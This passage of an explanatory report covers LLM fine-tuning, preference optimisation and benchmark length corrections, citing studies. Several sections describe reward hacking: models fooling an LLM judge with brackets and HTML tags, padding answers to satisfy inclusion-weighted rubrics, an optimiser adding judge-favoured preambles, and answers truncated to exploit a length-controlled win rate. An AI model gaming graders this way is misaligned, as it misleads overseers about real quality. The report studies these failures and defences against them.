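These results show that 1,000 examples can produce a convincing assistant, but they are weak evidence about where knowledge comes from, because a preference test can't separate knowledge from presentation. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) make this objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and support it with an experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared the two on new GSM8K problems, scoring the answers both against an answer key and with GPT-4o as the judge. They did the same with questions that need several facts in sequence.

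| | LIMA examples | Task examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% | |
| Mathematics, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% | |
| Multi-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% | 23% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model with less than a third of the accuracy. Some of those preferences may have been harmless choices between two wrong answers, but not all of them. The model trained on worked solutions was right on 46.5% of the problems. Even if the LIMA-trained model was also right on 14.7 points of those, and failed to win on another 15.6, at least

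$$46.5 - 14.7 - 15.6 = 16.2\%$$

of all the problems remain. On these, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The judge did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so it doesn't always favour a chatty style over a correct answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Across several kinds of task, accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$,

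$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The hypothesis is therefore roughly right about format, but wrong if it means that a few examples provide all the accuracy fine-tuning can add. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar result by separating shallow changes from deeper ones. The shallow changes were enough to make a base model's answers safe and non-toxic, but a gap remained in mathematics and factual accuracy.

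A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the reasoning ability was there all along and simply took more examples to bring out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make that version precise. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

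$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, and every bit of these counts toward its length. In these terms, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

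Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could reach strong performance on some of their tasks, which included mathematics, translation and instruction-following. When models had only been pretrained, reaching the best performance often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. The developers' further training made the abilities from pretraining much easier to use, so far shorter programs reached the same level.

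A short program can still change more than a model's style, though. A few kilobytes can hold a preference for bullet points or a better method for solving equations, and only the method raises accuracy. For a benchmark, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning creates an ability or uncovers one, as long as the model now solves problems it used to get wrong.

### Distilling reasoning from stronger models

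Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *reasoning distillation*, developers fine-tune a smaller model on both these steps and the final answers. DeepSeek did this with R1's outputs, and Guo and colleagues report that the smaller models outperformed the ordinary assistant versions of the same base models.

Independent tests support them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives scores for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was built from according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a similar model, OpenThinker3-7B, by fine-tuning an ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1.2 million examples from a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They used no reinforcement learning.

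| Distilled model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B model | AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | MATH500 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |

None of these scores depends on a judge's preferences. AIME scores have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points in the independent tests, but the gains are several times larger. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled test questions. They also set aside AIME 2025 and the version of LiveCodeBench in the table until they had finished choosing their training data.

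Part of such a gain can still come from format. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B solved 0.76% of GSM8K problems before training, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A score below 1% on school mathematics suggests that the original model rarely gave answers in the expected format, so the gain in ability is probably smaller than the gain in score. On the harder MATH test, training on final answers alone raised accuracy from 1% to 11%, and training on reasoning raised it only to between 12% and 16%.

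Format can't explain most of the OpenThoughts results. Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors nearly vanish after 100 examples, but Guha and colleagues found that scores kept rising as the number of examples grew from 316 to 31,600, and rose again with the final 1.2 million. Supervised fine-tuning can take a model most of the way to its final scores. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 94.4% on MATH and 69.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on reasoning alone, and 95.1% and 71.6% after all later stages of training.

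The distilled models do copy a manner of writing. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that one of them often used words such as "wait" and "maybe", went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives. Models trained only with reinforcement learning almost never used those words. Going back to check a step is part of the reasoning and can change the answer, so this report counts it as substance rather than style. Guha and colleagues found that filtering out probably wrong answers gave no significant benefit, which also suggests that the student learns a way of working more than a collection of correct results.

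### What remains of the 2023 conclusion

Gudibande and colleagues were too pessimistic about imitation, but reasoning distillation fits their narrower finding that accuracy improves on tasks the training data covers. OpenThinker3-7B was trained on about 14 times as many examples as their broad dataset contained, all of them in mathematics, programming and science. The 2023 data came mostly from questions people happened to ask ChatGPT, which rarely required answers that worked through a hard problem.

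Models trained on small datasets can also reach high accuracy if the base model is strong enough. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 worked solutions, and attributes this to mathematical knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Weaker models need more data. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training on 1,000 reasoning examples brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 10% on AIME and a 32-billion-parameter one to 37%. DeepSeek's distilled models of the same sizes, trained on far more data, reached 37% and 83%. These results agree with the emphasis in 2023 on better base models.

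A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several benchmarks. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a model learned more from its own reasoning than from DeepSeek-R1's, and attributed this to the student having to adapt to R1's unfamiliar style while also trying to improve. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that a little fine-tuning taught a one-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

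Distillation still does little to improve knowledge and skills that its data doesn't cover. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, compared with 12.7% for the model it started from. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports average scores of 0.6 for OpenThinker3-7B and 0.5 for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on a set of tasks in which a model has to act, such as repairing software or working in a command-line terminal. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of similar size trained for terminal work, averaged 26.0.

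## Training on preferences and judge rewards

*Preference optimisation* trains a model on comparisons between answers, whereas imitation fine-tuning gives it answers to copy. It makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that a rater or judge preferred. If the preferred answers are usually longer or more heavily formatted, the model learns to write that way too. In one experiment, this training more than doubled a model's judge score while its score on knowledge tests fell slightly. In other experiments, both kinds of score rose.

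### How DPO teaches length

One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

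Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A smaller value of the positive constant $\beta$ lets the model move further from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable, or the rejected answer less probable, relative to the frozen copy.

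The formula comes from a simpler goal, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving far from the frozen copy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible model for this goal as

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels and the DPO loss remains.

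A small example shows what this does to length. Suppose that two answers to a question have the same content, one in 100 words and one in 200, and that the model writes each half the time. A judge picks the longer one in 60 of 100 comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the loss is lowest when the odds of writing the longer answer are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

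Although the judge only mildly prefers longer answers, the model then writes the longer answer 98% of the time, and its average length rises from 150 words to 198. With $\beta = 1$, the model would write the longer answer only 60% of the time.

In practice, training usually stops before this optimum, and the preferred answers are often better as well as longer. But length can be a feature of preferred answers throughout the dataset, while the content of a good answer depends on the prompt. The model can also lengthen its answer to any new question, for example by making the token that ends an answer less likely.

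The loss itself depends on answer length, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 4 to the total for a 400-token answer but only 1 for a 100-token answer. The loss is therefore easier to lower when the preferred answer is long.

### Three models before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues tested DPO on three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. They used the same 60,000 or so preference pairs from UltraFeedback for all three. They evaluated the models on Arena-Hard-Auto and on a large set of tests with known answers. More than half of the world-knowledge questions in that set come from MMLU-Pro.

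| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

After DPO, the Magpie model's judge score rose by 22.8 points, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8. The fall is small but larger than chance would easily explain, since each knowledge score has a margin of error of about 0.5 points. After DPO, it still trailed the Tulu model on all three ground-truth measures, although its judge score was more than three times as high.

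The Magpie model's safety score also rose by 5.0 points, far outside the margin of 0.3, so DPO did more than change its style. Its instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of about 3.5, and none of the three changes in that column is clear. Some of the higher judge score may reflect helpfulness that the other tests don't measure.

The UltraChat row is less reliable because the paper reports different figures for it in another table. That table lists the model's starting Arena-Hard score as 4.36 instead of 9.2, and its safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5. DPO lowered the model's safety score according to this second set of figures.

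That second table compares five preference methods on the UltraChat model, none of which improved every score. IPO had the highest judge score, 15.7 on Arena-Hard, but the lowest scores for world knowledge and instruction following. ORPO raised both slightly and reached 11.5 on Arena-Hard, but its safety score fell from 47.9 to 43.1.

These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and a single preference dataset. GPT-4 models supplied both the preference labels in UltraFeedback and the verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto, so the training and the benchmark probably rewarded similar qualities. Feuer and colleagues note that earlier work also found a loss of knowledge after preference training, but only in small models.

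### Reinforcement learning with a judge as the reward

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a score for each. The score can come from an LLM judge or from a *reward model*, which developers train on preference pairs to output a single number. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

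$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers with the same substance, two in plain prose and two with headings. If the judge gives the plain answers a 7 and the others an 8, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized rewards are −1 for the plain answers and +1 for the others. Grades of 7.4 and 7.6 would produce the same normalized rewards. When the answers are equal in substance, a slight preference for headings therefore affects the update as much as a strong one, though random variation in the grades would weaken this effect.

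The reward can also keep rising after quality has stopped improving, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. In the notation used earlier, the judge score is $J = Q + T$, where $Q$ is substance and $T$ is style. A change that adds 0.3 to $T$ and subtracts 0.1 from $Q$ still raises $J$ by 0.2, so training reinforces it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why this tends to happen late in training. At first, answers with high rewards usually are better. Further training then leads the model towards answers unlike those the evaluator learned from, for which the score is a poor guide to quality. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one behind DPO, slows this process.

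The standard early experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). The researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised answers against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

A later experiment shows the same divergence with an LLM judge and a ground-truth benchmark. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge to grade its answers from 1 to 5. Although the judge had the correct answers, the model learned to fool it by adding brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. Two restraints on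 training, including the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, largely prevented this. A better judge also helped, and a weak judge with restrained training matched a stronger judge without it.

### When judge scores and accuracy both rise

A judge reward can also improve accuracy. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using GPT-5's grades as the reward. GPT-5 also graded the conversation test and part of the translation test, but the other tests in the table don't use a judge. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

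| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.5 → 72.0 | 32.0 → 92.0 |
| MATH | 49.8 → 43.2 | 19.8 → 56.2 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 11.2 → 7.2 | 6.3 → 21.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 41.2 → 45.2 | 14.3 → 18.2 |
| Translation, BLEU | 26.4 → 26.4 | 32.5 → 32.6 |
| Translation, GPT-5's grade | 79.2 → 84.4 | 84.5 → 88.9 |
| Conversation, GPT-5's grade | 69.0 → 71.3 | 71.7 → 78.3 |
| Average answer length | 153 → 203 | 1,064 → 1,462 |

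Qwen3-8B improved on every mathematics and programming test, but the 60-point rise on GSM8K probably overstates how much it learned. GSM8K answers count only if they follow a particular marker, so a model that uses another format scores zero. When Feng and colleagues used three standard reward models instead of GPT-5, Qwen3-8B fell to 0% on GSM8K for this reason. One of those versions scored 72.6% on the harder MATH test, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. Formatting may also explain Qwen3-8B's low starting score on GSM8K.

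Llama-3.1-8B's gain on GSM8K is too large to be chance, but the model did worse on MATH and LeetCode. Those losses are less certain because the tests have only 500 and 223 questions.

The translation results are closer to style gaming. GPT-5's grades rose by about 4 to 5 points for both models, while BLEU hardly changed, and a second translation test showed the same pattern. BLEU can miss real improvements, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. But GPT-5 graded the translations in both training and testing, so its grades alone can't show that the translations were better.

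Both models also wrote longer answers after training on GPT-5's grades. Feng and colleagues compared them with models trained by their own method, RLAR, in which an AI agent chooses a reward for each question. The reward may be a specialised reward model, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. They report that training on GPT-5's grades produced answers 30% longer than training that partly used rule-based rewards. Their table shows a larger gap, with Llama's answers 43% longer and Qwen's 48% longer than under RLAR.

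The longer answers weren't more accurate overall, and the RLAR models did at least slightly better on GSM8K, MATH and LeetCode. In conversation, where only GPT-5 judged the answers, the models trained on GPT-5's grades led by about 4 points. That lead could come from better conversation, from length, or from a closer match to GPT-5's preferences.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics should leave less room for a judge's preferences than an overall grade does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested rubrics as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as satisfied. They trained one version of the model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.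 A panel of three leading models that was not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results against the same criteria.

At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured what share all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
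| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was therefore false. In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In about a fifth, it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

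Training with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

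The way the rubrics were weighted is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers became much longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that they didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

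This result goes beyond style gaming, because the substance of the answers changed and partly got worse. It also shows that a judge's preference for length depends on the task. Three leading models of 2026 strongly preferred the shorter answers when they judged without a rubric, but preferred the longer ones when they were given a list of things to find.

Benchmarks that use rubrics can have the same weakness. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward answers for including things. On this benchmark, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But when judges rated the second model's HealthBench answers without the rubrics, they found the same pattern of losses as before.

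Developers can detect some of this during training by grading the same answers with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 steps and tracks the gap between the two scores. A growing gap suggests that the model is adapting to the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. These probabilities rose and fell with the panel's scores, and under the weak judge both stopped rising at about the same time.

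### Learning the judge's vocabulary

Optimising a prompt against a judge can go wrong in the same way, even though the model's weights stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically and repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The agent reviewed contract clauses for compliance problems and explained its decisions. An LLM judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's.

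The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems didn't change.

This is a small but nearly pure case of style gaming. Each compliance test had at most 19 cases, and Wahi ran each version once. At that size, a rate of 23.1% requires 13 cases, but 80.0% of 13 isn't a whole number. The two rates therefore probably cover different sets of cases, so the exact size of the increase means little. The unchanged precision is more informative because it comes from a separate measurement that the preamble couldn't affect.

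Wahi's remedy is a revised system in which fixed rules can reject a change that an LLM judge has approved, and the judge can't overrule them. Wahi acknowledges that such rules can't replace a judge for some tasks, such as deciding whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing.

### Removing length from the reward

Benchmark operators can correct scores for length after the fact, but developers can also try to stop the model from learning the habit. One way is to add a penalty of $\alpha$ per word to the reward behind DPO. Repeating the derivation then adds a term to the expression inside $\sigma$:

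$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer. In the earlier example, the judge's 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$, and the answers differ by 100 words. If $\alpha$ is 0.00405, the new term accounts for the whole preference, and the model continues to write each answer half the time.

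This variant, called R-DPO, has had little effect. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, it scored 13.6 on Arena-Hard and 21.7 on world knowledge, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 13.8 and 21.4. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO and a simpler length penalty over several rounds of DPO and found that both shortened the answers only a little.

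Another approach is to correct the reward model before using it. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and adds a separate length term to account for any remaining effect of length. Balancing the data alone may not be enough. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model whose training data had no explicit preference for length. Models trained with corrected reward models did no worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

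Rescaling the reward has shortened answers far more. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a length penalty creates a shortcut, because even a useless answer earns more by being shorter. Their method instead divides the reward $R$ by a quantity that grows with length:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the model's answers to the same prompt. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an answer twice the average length needs a reward about 9% higher to match one of average length.

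In preference training with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the reward as much as ordinary GRPO did, with much shorter answers on average. The answers grew moderately at first, then became shorter. Much of the extra length under ordinary GRPO was therefore not needed for a high reward, but the gain in reward could still come from other features of style as well as better substance. Li and colleagues also tested the method on mathematics, with answer keys as the reward. It reached 88.7% on MATH500 with 2,405 tokens per answer, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for ordinary GRPO.

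However, removing the reward for length can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token, and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions with free-form answers) | 56% | 41% |
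| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

MMLU accuracy didn't change, so the model probably still had the knowledge but used it less well in free-form answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour the more confident tone that results. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at its original level, which is some counterevidence to the knowledge losses found after DPO.

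They also found that a correction can look successful on a fixed set of answers but fail in use. One published method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to select the best of several answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

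A convincing test therefore has to measure confidence and flattery, as well as length and accuracy, in the answers that a model produces after training on the corrected reward or that the reward selects. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence.

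## Correcting scores for length and formatting

Benchmark operators can estimate how much length and heavy formatting add to a model's score and subtract that amount. AlpacaEval introduced a correction for length in 2024, and Chatbot Arena followed with one for length and markdown. These corrections move some models by ten places or more in the rankings. However, they adjust only for the features that operators measure, and they treat useful detail the same as padding. Operators can also change the judge's task, for example by supplying a reference answer or removing the formatting before the judge reads the text.

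### A win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct AlpacaEval by estimating the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They call the result the *length-controlled win rate*. To get it, they fit a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, the baseline $b$ and a question $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$'s answer is

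$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\sigma$ again converts a number into a probability.

The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline and is the same for every question.

The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of such differences. The function $\tanh$ flattens large values. It turns a difference of one standard deviation into 0.76, two into 0.96 and three into 0.995, so beyond two standard deviations, extra length barely changes the term. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.

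The last term accounts for how hard each question is for the baseline, measured by $\gamma_x$. A baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, for instance. The $\psi$ coefficients set how much that difficulty matters for a given model. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

To correct the score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all the questions:

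$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)\right].$$

Suppose that a model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the question term, the two win rates are

$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) \approx 59\% \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(-0.4) \approx 40\%.$$

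The model seems to beat the baseline, but it would lose if their answers were the same length. Tripling the length difference would raise the uncorrected score only to 64%, because the effect of length levels off as the difference grows.

The difficulty values come from a single regression over all the models. The other coefficients are then fit separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if a model scores 40% against the baseline, the baseline scores 60% against the model. Dividing a win rate by answer length wouldn't preserve these properties.

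### How much length control removes

The correction greatly reduced the effect of telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, but it helped less with some other models. The table shows length-controlled win rates for the answers whose uncorrected scores appeared earlier. The last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
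|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 41.4 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The last two models' gaps grew in points partly because the correction raised their scores overall. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. But a developer could still raise a model's score by prompting it for more detail. Claude 2.1's detailed answers score 1.7 times as high as its concise ones after the correction, compared with 2.7 times before. Claude 2.1 ranks below the standard Mixtral when its answers are concise and well above it when they are detailed.

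Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because an instruction to be concise can remove useful content. A model that is verbose on every question could also keep much of its advantage from length. If its answers are always between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ value is close to 1 for every question, so the length term hardly varies and the regression can't separate it from the model term.

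On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, length control mostly helped commercial models that gave short answers. Several open models trained on preferences did worse under it.

| Model | Answer length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
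| Snorkel's Mistral, trained with DPO | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral, trained with KTO | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Yi 34B, trained with PairRM | 107% | 31.2% | 28.8% | down 8 |

Before the correction, the Snorkel model was more than twice as likely as the June 2023 GPT-4 to beat the baseline, but afterwards the two were level. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. The result doesn't show intent, since preference training can lengthen answers even when no one is targeting AlpacaEval. Changes in rank can also exaggerate small differences. Guanaco 13B, near the bottom of the leaderboard, lost 12 places but only 0.5 points.

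The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also like longer answers, so a higher correlation shows that the corrected judge agrees better with people's preferences but doesn't show that it measures substance alone. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

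### Cutting answers short to exploit the correction

A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer can keep an answer at about the baseline's length if it clearly beats the baseline's answer, and cut every other answer to a few characters. The judge then prefers almost all of the full-length answers and rejects almost all of the short ones. The regression used to correct for length attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would often win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

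Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers and found that the shortened set had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. To keep truncation from inflating scores, they added *regularisation*, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient. The regression then attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. This reduced the truncated set's length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on models whose answers had not been truncated.

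Truncating answers wouldn't have helped GPT-4 itself, because the leaderboard's versions of GPT-4 score between 30% and 38% with their full answers. A weak model could gain more. The truncated set won only 3.7% of the time, so a model that clearly beats the baseline on a small share of questions might produce similar data. Alpaca 7B's length-controlled win rate with its standard prompt is 5.9%, about half of what the truncated set scored even with the penalty.

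The paper also compares length control with two simpler corrections. *Length normalisation* divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. *Length balancing* calculates one win rate for questions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and another for those where it is shorter, then averages the two.

| Correction | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across length prompts | Points gained by truncation |
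|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length control | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length normalisation | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

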